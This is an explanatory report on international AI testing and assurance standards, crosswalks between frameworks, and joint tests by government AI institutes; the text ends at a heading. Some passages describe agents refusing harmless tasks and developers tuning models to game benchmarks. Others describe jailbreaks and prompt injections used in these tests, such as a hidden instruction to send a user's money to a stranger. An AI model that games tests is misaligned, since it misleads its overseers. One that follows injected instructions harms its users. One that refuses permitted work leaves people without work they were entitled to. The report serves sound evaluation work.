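# International standards for AI testing and assurance: interoperability and the inclusion of low- and middle-income countries

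## What AI testing, assurance and standards are

International standards for AI testing and assurance are documents, agreed in recognised bodies, that describe how to examine an AI system and how to vouch for the result. They are meant to let a buyer or regulator in one country understand a test run in another. The field is young, and NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), published by the US government's adviser on telecommunications policy, called the shortage of agreed standards for evaluating AI a barrier to assurance. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, observes that people in advanced economies have done most of the work in the field, largely in English and with their own risks in mind.

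Much of the vocabulary is older than AI. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, first compiled it for certifying manufactured goods, and ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) gives the current definitions. These definitions fit AI reasonably well, though less well when a product keeps changing after the test.

### Testing, audit and assurance

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines after they go home. The supplier, a small software company, has built it on a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time). The supplier rents this model from a large developer and has added the hospital's leaflets, written instructions and a filter for dangerous requests.

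Testing is the narrowest of the terms. ISO/IEC define it as "determination of one or more characteristics" of an object according to a procedure. The supplier might ask the chatbot 500 typical questions, have two pharmacists mark the answers, and report that 96% were correct. AI researchers usually call this evaluation, and the two words are interchangeable. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to provoke harmful behaviour. These tests all produce findings, but somebody still has to judge whether 96% is good enough for patients.

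The requirements for an audit must exist before the auditor starts, because they determine what information to collect. The auditor might read the supplier's test report, go through the complaints and interview staff, then work out how far the company meets each requirement. In everyday usage, "audit" has a looser meaning. The accounting firm PwC told NTIA that, without an accepted body of standards behind the word, readers can't tell how much work the auditor did or how qualified the auditor was.

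Conformity assessment is the general term for showing whether something meets stated requirements. It includes testing, audit, inspection, certification and accreditation.

Assurance is broader still. Dias defines it as assessing and communicating whether an AI model, a system or one of its components is trustworthy, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) defines it in nearly the same words. Interviews with patients about how the chatbot affected their care can count as assurance even though nobody has set a requirement for them to meet. Because the definition includes communication, a supplier that runs excellent tests but keeps the results to itself has given the hospital no assurance.

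### From a claim to a certificate

The supplier tells the hospital that the chatbot's advice agrees with the leaflets and that it passes urgent cases to a nurse. ISO/IEC distinguish two ways of checking such claims. Verification confirms a claim about something that has already happened, such as the 96% score. Validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible, such as the claim that the chatbot will suit elderly patients who take several drugs. The hospital is buying for future use, so it needs more than a true report of a past score.

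Someone must next turn the claim into a requirement precise enough to test, such as "no more than one dangerous answer in a thousand", and choose a test method: which questions to ask, how many, in which languages, and who marks the answers. The method limits what the result can show. If testers draw 500 questions at random and find no dangerous answers, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about six in a thousand. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no more than one in a thousand, they would need roughly 3,000 questions with no dangerous answers.

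A laboratory runs the test and reports the result. A certification body then reviews the evidence and issues a certificate if it decides that the chatbot meets the requirement. The name for a statement of conformity depends on who makes it. The supplier is the first party, and its statement is called a declaration. The hospital is the second party; it may test the chatbot itself, but ISO/IEC have no special term for a buyer's statement. Certification has to come from a third party, which is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. An outside consultant who acts for the supplier and under its control is still doing first-party work.

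The hospital also needs a reason to trust the certifier, and accreditation provides one. Accreditation is a third party's formal confirmation that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in specified tasks. BSI, the UK's national standards body, also sells certification. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* lists UKAS in Britain, RvA in the Netherlands and ANAB in the United States as accreditors for its AI management certificates. Accreditation is optional, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it may still be reputable.

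Accreditation of bodies that examine AI products directly has barely begun. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) reports ANAB's first accreditation of an inspection programme for the safety of physical AI, such as robots. That programme would not cover a hospital chatbot. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, planned for the third quarter of 2026, is a closer fit because it is meant for firms that test generative AI applications, which produce text, images or other content. The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology authority, states that accrediting a tester does not certify any AI system as safe.

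The hospital, or a health regulator, then relies on the certificate without repeating the test. Whether a regulator abroad would do so depends partly on agreements between accreditors. The certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee, and it can go out of date. ISO/IEC use "surveillance" for the repeated assessment that keeps a statement of conformity valid, and the body that issued the statement can suspend or withdraw it. This vocabulary was made for manufactured goods and fits AI less well. A kettle leaves the factory in its final form, but the developer may update the frontier model underneath the chatbot a week after the laboratory has finished testing. Under the Singapore programme's terms, an assessment does not cover such later changes.

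### The model, the chatbot and the company

A test result or certificate may apply to a frontier model, a chatbot or the company that supplies the chatbot, and buyers can easily mistake which one it covers.

Tests of the frontier model might measure its general medical knowledge or its ability to assist a cyberattack. They are useful to the hospital but cannot show how the finished chatbot behaves. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives two reasons, context and complexity. A clinic tolerates fewer errors than a staff helpdesk does, and an application joins the model to other data and software, each of which can fail. If the chatbot fetched the leaflet for the wrong drug and summarised it accurately, a test of the model alone would miss the error. The foundation's pilot, launched in February 2025, therefore required outside testers to examine whole applications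 that were in use or about to be. It matched 17 organisations that had deployed such applications with 16 testing firms.

A system's good behaviour also doesn't show that the model underneath is safe. A chatbot may behave well because the supplier's filter blocks dangerous requests, while the same model would answer them for a customer who uses it without the filter. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act treats systems and models separately, regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

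The main standard for certifying the company, rather than its product, is ISO/IEC 42001. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the roles, risk procedures and routines for improvement by which an organisation governs its AI. A supplier's certificate shows the hospital that these arrangements exist, but not how often the chatbot gets a dose wrong. The certificate still has some value, because a test covers the chatbot at one point in time, while a management system covers what happens afterwards, including who acts when a nurse reports a bad answer.

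BSI sells the two kinds of evidence separately. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes a service, announced in October 2026, that tests finished applications of large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind most chatbots) for qualities such as correctness, factual consistency and toxicity. BSI offers this alongside its existing certification to ISO/IEC 42001. A third service, between the two, assesses how well a company manages the risks of a single product.

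Formal standards for AI management are further along than those for AI testing. ISO/IEC 42001 was published in 2023, and ISO/IEC 42006, which covers the bodies that certify against it, followed in 2025. *International Standards on AI*, an overview by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), lists ISO/IEC 42007, on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, as still a draft, open for comment until 3 November 2026. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. For now, it is easier for the hospital to ask for a management certificate under a settled international standard than for a chatbot test under one.

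### The main bodies

Several kinds of organisation write these documents or carry out the tests. The examples from ITU and IEEE below come from ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

- **ISO**, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes international standards in most fields through committees of national standards bodies, and certifies nobody itself.
- **IEC**, the International Electrotechnical Commission, does the same for electrical and electronic technology, and writes AI standards jointly with ISO in a committee known as SC 42.
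- **ITU**, the International Telecommunication Union, is the United Nations agency for telecommunications; its AI standards include test protocols for medical software.
- **IEEE**, a professional association of engineers, issues its own standards, among them IEEE 7000 on addressing ethical concerns during design.
- **CEN and CENELEC** write European standards, including those that support the AI Act.
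- **NIST**, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, develops measurement methods and voluntary guidance such as its AI Risk Management Framework, and has tested commercial face recognition software since 2002.
- **Government AI institutes**, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, study and test the most advanced models, chiefly for serious risks to safety and security.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

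A technical standard is voluntary in that publication alone does not oblige anyone to follow it. NTIA distinguishes requirements, which use "shall", from guidelines, which mostly use "should" or "may". Many AI standards also do not set limits. Standards bodies hesitate to settle questions of value on their own, so a standard could tell a laboratory how to count dangerous answers without stating how many are too many. NTIA concludes that compliance with such a standard does not show that anyone has managed the risk acceptably, and that a separate legal or regulatory requirement is needed to set the norm and compel adherence.

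A contract is the simplest way to make a standard binding. If the hospital requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification in its tender, a supplier without the certificate loses the sale, even though no law has changed.

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that works more indirectly. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system but leaves the detail open, so the European Commission asked for a standard to supply it. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) explains that the resulting standard, EN 18286, was written specifically for the Act's requirements, unlike ISO/IEC 42001. In October 2026 the Commission published a reference to EN 18286 in the EU's Official Journal, the first time it had done so for a standard supporting the Act. According to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm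 Arthur Cox, this gives a provider that applies the standard a presumption of conformity with Article 17, meaning that authorities start by assuming it complies. A provider may instead prove compliance another way, at its own trouble and expense.

The presumption applies only to the article it concerns. It would not establish that the hospital's chatbot is accurate, because the Act covers accuracy in a different article. Not every hospital chatbot would be high-risk, either. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the high-risk duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

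### "LMIC" and "Global South"

Low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), such as Kenya and Bangladesh, are those whose national income per person is below the World Bank's threshold for high income. The category is useful because the Bank publishes a list of the countries in it, but it is a poor guide to what a country can do with AI. India has data centres able to run AI models and a dedicated AI safety institute, while many smaller LMICs have neither. A country can also leave the group when its income rises, without having gained any testing laboratories.

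"Global South" is a political and historical term with no agreed membership. Dias acknowledges that it can have negative connotations but keeps it because many developing nations use it themselves and because it points to a shared history of colonialism and dependency. Dias also stresses that the term covers countries with very different concerns about AI. Fraud by criminal groups is a leading concern in Southeast Asia, while Pacific island nations worry about environmental damage and control over indigenous data. In practice, Dias follows the International Monetary Fund's list of emerging and developing economies, which differs from the World Bank's classification. Chile and Saudi Arabia, for example, are developing economies on the Fund's list but high-income countries on the Bank's. A figure for the "Global South" may therefore not hold for LMICs.

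Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia, and most said that the term "AI assurance" was not widely used in the Global South. The same work is usually called "responsible AI", "AI compliance" or "trust and safety". A hospital there that advertised for an assurance provider might therefore get few replies, and a survey that counted only firms using the word "assurance" would miss some that do the work.

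## What interoperability between testing regimes means

Interoperability between testing regimes is the degree to which people in one country can use the terms, methods, evidence and decisions from another country's AI testing. Suppose the hospital chatbot passes a test in its supplier's home country, and the supplier then wants to sell it to a hospital abroad. The foreign hospital may understand the test report but doubt the method, or trust the method but have no legal basis for relying on the result.

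*Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho et al., 2025), a United Nations University report on China, South Korea, Singapore and the UK, distinguishes ethical, legal and technical interoperability. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) distinguishes only regulatory and technical interoperability, and it mostly uses "technical" to mean that AI systems can connect to one another, for example that one company's AI agent can hand a task to another company's. This has little to do with testing, since two agents can exchange messages perfectly even if their makers tested them in ways that can't be compared. For tests, it helps to separate five levels of interoperability: shared terms, shared methods, shared tools and data formats, shared reporting of evidence, and legal acceptance.

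### The five levels

Two regimes share terms when a word has the same definition in both. If two countries define a "dangerous answer" as one that could injure a patient who followed it, a reader abroad knows what the testers were counting. The testers may still count differently. One pharmacist might mark a missing warning about alcohol as dangerous, while another might let it pass. Faveri and colleagues give an example from outside AI. In 2011 the European Commission recommended a definition of "nanomaterial" under which at least half the particles must measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. Laboratories classified identical materials differently because they used different measuring techniques.

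Shared methods would have prevented this. A method sets out the test procedure, including how testers choose questions, how often they ask each one and who marks the answers. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology authority, attempts to set a common method for products like the hospital chatbot. It is voluntary and draws on the 2025 pilot that paired deployers with outside testers. Laboratories in Singapore and Kenya could both follow it while using different questions, languages and pass marks.

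Laboratories that share tools and data formats can run the same software and load each other's questions and results. AI Verify, Singapore's framework for testing AI systems, comes with open-source testing software. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* also offers a program that records a company's answers to a checklist and produces a summary report. Laboratories using the same software can still run different tests. One may test the chatbot with its safety filter on and another with it off, or they may test versions released a week apart.

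When regimes share a reporting format, developers disclose their evidence under the same headings. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) points to the G7's 2023 code of conduct for advanced AI, and companies can report how they follow it through a common framework run by the OECD. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has published a sample safety document for developers, based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Two developers could enter very different limits in its section on acceptable risk. A common format is also of little use if companies keep the evidence to themselves. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* reports that some groups are experimenting with continuous audits, but the data seldom leaves the organisation that produced it.

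Legal acceptance means that an authority treats foreign evidence as satisfying its own rules. Faveri and colleagues cite a 2025 letter in which OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with the EU code, or with agreements between developers and the US government's AI testing centre, as meeting state requirements. Compliance would then have the same legal effect, though the underlying tests and paperwork might differ. Conversely, a regulator may have no power to accept a foreign laboratory's result even if the laboratory uses the same terms, method, software and report format as a domestic one.

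### Harmonisation and equivalence

Harmonisation means adopting one common rule, while equivalence means keeping different rules and judging that they achieve the same end. Suppose one country allows a medical chatbot no more than one dangerous answer in a thousand. Its neighbour sets no limit but requires a nurse to check every answer before the patient sees it. They would harmonise by both adopting the limit or both requiring the nurse's check. They would recognise equivalence if they compared how well each rule protects patients and concluded that either was good enough.

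Interoperability can require less than either. The neighbour could keep its own rule, decline to call the first country's rule equivalent, and still use that country's test report to estimate how many bad answers its nurses will have to catch. Mutual recognition goes further, because each country promises to accept the other's results.

Equivalence is probably the hardest of these to establish for AI. The authorities have to agree on what they are trying to achieve, then find evidence that both rules achieve it. In the hospital example, a test score alone would not be enough evidence, because the nurse's effect shows up only in what happens to patients. To grant OpenAI's request on these grounds, California would have to judge that the EU code protects Californians about as well as its own law does.

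The literature often blurs harmonisation and interoperability. Faveri and colleagues state in a footnote that the two are effectively the same concept, since both simplify the rules. Their best example suggests otherwise. Countries agreed on the dimensions of shipping containers without harmonising their road laws, and goods now move easily between places with different speed limits and different sides of the road to drive on. Chin and colleagues describe legal interoperability as a "third way" between fragmentation and harmonisation, although they also list harmonisation among the means of achieving it. The distinction matters in negotiations. If interoperability required a single rule, a country that wanted a stricter pass mark would be obstructing it, but countries can share a report format and still set different pass marks.

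### A crosswalk between Singapore and the United States

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of two frameworks. AI Verify is a voluntary set of tests and checks, organised under 11 principles such as safety, fairness and accountability. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework groups its guidance into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A crosswalk that NIST made with IMDA matched the two frameworks' broad categories (NIST, 2023). In May, NIST (2025) published a more detailed one, which covers more than 200 suggested actions from its profile for generative AI. Three of its rows show the format. The crosswalk gives only the codes in the first two columns; the third column, added here, summarises what each AI Verify process involves.

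| NIST action | AI Verify process | What the process asks for |
|---|---|---|
| MS-2.7-004 | Security 5.2.1 | Assess the security threats to the system |
| MS-2.7-007 | Safety 4.1.1 | Test for harmful output |
| MS-2.7-008 | Safety 4.3.2 | Reassess the risks when the model is adapted |

For example, NIST action MS-2.7-007 is matched with AI Verify process Safety 4.1.1. The NIST action is to red-team a system for resilience to attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The AI Verify process is to test regularly for possible harms, such as hallucination (made-up content) and toxicity. To carry it out, a company chooses benchmarks that suit the product, runs them together with red teaming, and has its own staff decide whether the scores are acceptable.

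The match shows that the two requirements overlap. If a US hospital asks the chatbot's Singaporean supplier for evidence on MS-2.7-007, the supplier knows which of its files to open. But the file may contain only tests for hallucination and toxicity. The supplier would then have done reasonable work under Safety 4.1.1 without trying a prompt injection, and the hospital could not learn this from the crosswalk, which has no column for differences. The same AI Verify process is also matched to eight other NIST actions, under headings that include privacy and fairness. One round of testing is unlikely to satisfy all nine.

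Matching the two frameworks also does not set a pass mark. *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, from the privacy and technology think tank FPF, notes that AI Verify measures performance without passing or failing a system. It also explains that the 2023 crosswalk left out AI Verify's technical tests because the NIST framework has no testing software to match them with. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page, which lists such tables, includes a disclaimer that a listing does not imply that either document fully covers the other.

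Official descriptions of the crosswalks have been more favourable. When the first one appeared, the AI Verify Foundation announced that companies could use AI Verify to achieve the desired outcomes of both frameworks. It called this a step towards harmonisation, though neither government had changed its framework to match the other's. According to the Foundation, Singapore's digital minister said in 2025 that he or she expected the new mapping to help businesses meet their AI safety obligations in both countries. The mapping may well save businesses paperwork, but both frameworks are voluntary, so a match between them cannot by itself fulfil a legal duty.

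A crosswalk can be more informative than this. NIST describes the one between its framework and Japan's AI guidelines for business as having a column for notable similarities and differences. In a summary of some entries by DataGuidance, a regulatory research service, both documents treat attacks on AI systems as a risk, for example, but NIST's puts more emphasis on red teaming as a response. A supplier that had followed only the Japanese guidelines would learn from such an entry that it might have more testing to do.

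Crosswalks also go out of date. The 2023 table matches a NIST category on workforce diversity and inclusion to 11 AI Verify entries. According to the notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House has since told the agency to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, and a revision is in progress, so someone will have to redo that row.

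Joining several crosswalks is also risky if each match means only that two requirements overlap. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Combining it with a crosswalk from NIST to AI Verify could link a NIST action to an ISO requirement because they overlap with different parts of the same AI Verify process, even though they have nothing in common with each other.

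### The proposal for one open glossary

Much of the work of making a crosswalk is deciding whether terms have the same meaning in both documents. ITU reported in 2025 that ISO, NIST, ITU, IEEE, the OECD and others have rich vocabularies for risk, control and evidence, but that these overlap only partially. This makes translating between them slow and error-prone, and makes test results hard to compare across borders. The point came from a discussion among experts, and ITU gives no count of the conflicting terms. ICC also finds that standards bodies use different terminology for risk, transparency and robustness, but says it is unclear whether this leads to significant differences in practice.

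The remedy ITU reports is to map the terms in existing standards into a single open glossary, then invite the standards bodies to check and refine it. This seems a modest and sensible project. Translating between every pair of vocabularies from the five bodies ITU names would take ten tables, whereas a common glossary needs only five mappings. The glossary would not have to impose a single definition of each term, since an entry for "robustness" could list what each body means by it and how those meanings differ.

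Its benefits would mostly be limited to terminology. Chin and colleagues warn that even countries that share a word such as "privacy" or "security" interpret it according to their own law and culture. The nanomaterial laboratories still disagreed even though they shared a definition, down to the number of nanometres.

### The roadmap in "Aiming for AI Interoperability"

The most detailed plan for going further is by Faveri and colleagues. CEIMIA, a Montreal centre of AI expertise, completed it in November 2025 and released it more widely in January 2026 with funding from Google's philanthropic arm. The plan sets out separate roadmaps for standards bodies, civil society, governments and companies over about five years.

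Standards bodies would first publish crosswalks between regimes such as the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, and a common description of what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. They would then speed up their work, producing preliminary documents within 18 months of a proposal. Next, certification would cover both the company's management and the product itself, and international accreditation networks would be extended to AI. Countries could add their own requirements to a small common core. The last phase would bring in smaller firms, Indigenous communities and under-represented countries. Meanwhile, governments would agree on definitions and measurement methods in the first 18 months, run pilots, and establish mutual recognition of audits and certificates between the second and fourth years.

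The claim by Faveri and colleagues that official crosswalk tools are absent doesn't hold up well. By the time they finished, NIST listed official crosswalks made with Singapore and Japan, and one of its own from January 2023 that covered the proposed AI Act. Their complaint is fairer if it concerns binding law, since no listed crosswalk establishes that a company complying with one country's statute also complies with another's. The Singapore example also suggests that the number of crosswalks published is a weak measure of progress. The roadmap proposes to track a better one, which is whether regulators and companies adopt them.

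The plan's urgency rests on the claim that standards and certification "cannot be retrofitted" once incompatible practices take hold. The evidence comes from four case studies, but the one on nanomaterials partly contradicts this claim. The definition of nanomaterials dates from 2011, and the NanoDefine project, which produced common measuring methods, ran from 2013 to 2018. The methods were therefore retrofitted, successfully by the paper's own account. An earlier start might have been cheaper, as the paper argues, but it does not measure the difference.

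Faveri and colleagues' case study of environmental data shows the danger of starting with the wrong standard. The EU's INSPIRE Directive of 2007 set technical rules designed for static datasets. When air quality monitors began to supply live data, the Netherlands had to build costly software to make the two compatible. Faveri and colleagues conclude that standards should be both early and adaptable. Elsewhere they suggest reconciling these aims by publishing informal technical reports while a field is immature, writing formal standards once methods settle, and adding certification where the public interest calls for it. By that rule, certification of AI products should wait for reliable tests. Under the roadmap's timetable, governments would recognise each other's certificates within four years, whether or not such tests exist.

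Comparing test results across laboratories is also likely to be harder for AI than it was for NanoDefine, whose laboratories could share samples of the same material and compare their measurements of a physical length. There is no agreed unit for the safety of a chatbot, and the model may change while laboratories are testing it. ITU notes that models now update weekly.

### Common methods or a variety of them

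The first argument for common testing methods is that they avoid duplicate tests. If three countries each require their own test of the hospital chatbot, the supplier pays three times for what may be nearly the same information. ICC argues that overlapping standards and compliance schemes raise the cost of doing business, and that international standards help small firms in particular. ICC represents businesses, but its point about small firms is plausible because a large developer can spread the cost of extra tests over many more customers. Faveri and colleagues recall that when mobile networks split between two incompatible standards in the 1990s, large companies coped, but small handset makers could not afford to support both.

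No one knows how much common AI tests would save. Faveri and colleagues cite an estimate by the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum that effective digital trade rules raise digital trade by 11% to 44% in successive years. That estimate covers digital trade rules in general, so it does not measure the return on a common test.

The other benefit is that results can be compared. A hospital choosing between two chatbots learns little from scores of 96% and 93% if the suppliers asked different questions and marked the answers differently. With a common test, it can at least tell which chatbot did better on the same task.

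But the science of AI testing is young. ITU observes that most of the dozens of existing benchmarks measure accuracy or speed, and few cover rare but dangerous cases, long-term planning or social influence. If governments made today's benchmarks the common standard, they might entrench these gaps. Developers would also have a strong reason to tune their models to the official test, and scores could rise without the models becoming safer. Using a variety of tests gives some protection. When two laboratories use different methods and both find a chatbot safe, a flaw in one method is less likely to explain the result. If they disagree, the disagreement is worth investigating, and a single shared test would not have revealed it.

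Participants in discussions reported by ITU wanted to achieve interoperability through voluntary frameworks and technical standards while respecting national laws. A country may reasonably care more about fraud than about cyberattacks, or accept a less accurate chatbot where people would otherwise get no medical advice.

The worry about locking in a bad test applies to the choice of questions, the marking and the pass mark. It applies much less to common definitions, file formats and report headings, which make a test easier to understand whatever its quality and would also help researchers discover that a popular test is bad. There is a good case for agreeing on those now and keeping the tests themselves open to competition for longer.

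Some common tests would still be useful in the meantime, as long as countries could add their own and replace the common ones when they stopped being useful. ITU's participants hoped that a test run in Nairobi would one day be given the same weight in New York, which would be hard if the two cities had no test in common. But running both a common test and a local one costs more than running either alone. A large institute can afford both, while a country with one small laboratory might have to choose between the test that foreigners recognise and the one that addresses its own risks.

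## Comparability: joint tests by government institutes

A common test only helps across borders if laboratories in different countries get similar results when they run it. Government AI institutes tried running common tests in three joint exercises between October 2024 and July 2025. The exercises were small and used models that are now old, but they show how much a result can depend on who runs the test.

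### Repeatability, reproducibility and comparability

A test is repeatable if the same laboratory gets nearly the same result when it runs the test again on the same model with the same setup. It is reproducible if another laboratory, using its own staff and equipment, gets nearly the same result by following the same method. Two results are comparable if a difference between them reflects a difference between the things tested, such as two models or two languages, rather than a difference in how they were tested.

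Suppose a laboratory in Singapore tests the hospital chatbot twice and finds 96% and 95.8% of its answers correct. The test looks repeatable. A laboratory in Kenya then puts the same questions to the same version and reports 90%, because the laboratory's software cuts off long answers. The result has not been reproduced, and neither laboratory could find out why by rerunning its own test. Now suppose the Singapore laboratory gives a rival chatbot 93%. The hospital can reasonably compare this with Singapore's 96%, but if it used Kenya's 90% instead, it would buy the worse chatbot.

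### The Network

The institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that they signed a mission statement there and reviewed their first joint test. Slides by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, list three areas of work: AI-generated content, testing, and risk assessment for advanced systems. The slides list the United States as the first chair and the post as undecided from the Paris AI summit in February 2025 until July.

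The members confirmed the new name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with the UK as Network Coordinator. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) instead emphasises that the US takes part to further practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The US member, a centre within NIST, has changed names twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

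Unlike ISO and IEC, the Network doesn't write formal standards. Kenya is its only African member.

### The pilot: one model, three laboratories

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes this pilot as a proof of concept. The members used well-known public benchmarks. They wanted to study the testing more than the model, so they accepted that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to show differences between good models.

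For GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning before answering. The US institute measured 96.4% correct, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%, even though Singapore had used the same eight examples as the US. The institutes then exchanged code and read each other's records. They traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long the model's reasoning could be. After they corrected these, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The software had caused nearly all of the 6.5-point gap between Singapore and the US, which a reader would have had no reason to suspect from either score alone.

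The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes some questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The institutes deliberately wrote their prompts differently for this test. The score, out of 100, combines the share of the model's answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer that the model gives.

| Institute | Worked examples | Model writes out its reasoning | Instructions | Score |
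|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

None of these scores is a mistake. The US institute spent extra time tuning its prompts to the benchmark, which makes sense if the aim is to find out how well the model can do. The UK's plain instructions are closer to what an ordinary user might type. A regulator who saw 73.3 from one country and 82.7 from another could easily conclude that the scores came from two different models. The US prompts differed from the UK's in both reasoning and instructions, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

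Only the US institute ran the last benchmark, a set of knowledge questions in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples of reasoning in the prompts were all in English, which may explain part of the gap. The members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests, and they followed this advice in their next exercise.

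### The language exercise

In early 2025 the members studied whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The members selected 699 prompts from three existing datasets and translated them, in full or in part, to produce over 6,000 new prompts. The original set included 251 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The others concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Singapore's institute ran both models in all ten languages. The members then divided up the languages, and their annotators marked an answer as acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable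 harm.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but Vij and colleagues do not disclose which was which. Most languages did slightly worse than English, though all stayed within about 10–15% of it. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below it for the other. Jailbreak prompts led to unacceptable answers most often. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models answered only about half of them acceptably.

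In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in a single category. A hospital in Kenya that knew only the average gap between the models, about 11 points, could badly underestimate how much its choice of model mattered.

The exercise also had a cybersecurity strand, which the UK led. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the UK ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and on a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea translated cybersecurity tasks so that members could compare performance across languages. This time the members agreed on the prompts beforehand and all read the results in Inspect, the UK institute's software. They found that this saved time they would otherwise have spent reconciling their records,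 as they had in the pilot.

### The agent exercise

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in steps by using software tools, such as an email program or a database. The Network published its testing exercise on agents in July 2025, to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Nine members took part, not including the United States. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for both strands of the exercise. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on cybersecurity.

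For the first strand, the members prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others combined a harmless request with a prompt injection, such as a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was easy to handle carelessly, such as a request to post some tweets from a file in which one contained a password. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the tools they required. All the tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage.

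The members tested two agents, one built on a larger closed model and the other on a smaller open one. The larger model passed about 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one averaged about 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%.

These figures look much worse than the 85.1% and 73.7% of the language exercise, but the 77% of tasks that the smaller model did not pass include more than harmful actions. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, on some tasks, if it could not use its tools. In English, agents failed to execute about 30% of the harmless tasks. The pass rate is also calculated over all tasks, including any that annotators had marked as impossible to judge. An agent that struggles with its tools could therefore get the same score as one that does harm. Seah and colleagues read the results only as a sign that safety is harder to achieve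 in agents than in conversation. The results don't seem to support a stronger conclusion, because the models, tasks and scoring rules all differ between the two exercises.

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two other open models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered the success rate of one model but not the other. The success rate levelled off before the agents had used a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million barely increased it.

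Ignoring these settings would be risky. In the pilot, prompting changed a score by more than nine points, and the Network's later guidance cites British work in which larger budgets raised success rates on cybersecurity tasks. A setting that has no effect on a weak model may strongly affect a stronger one, so testers have to record it either way.

### What 156 tasks can show

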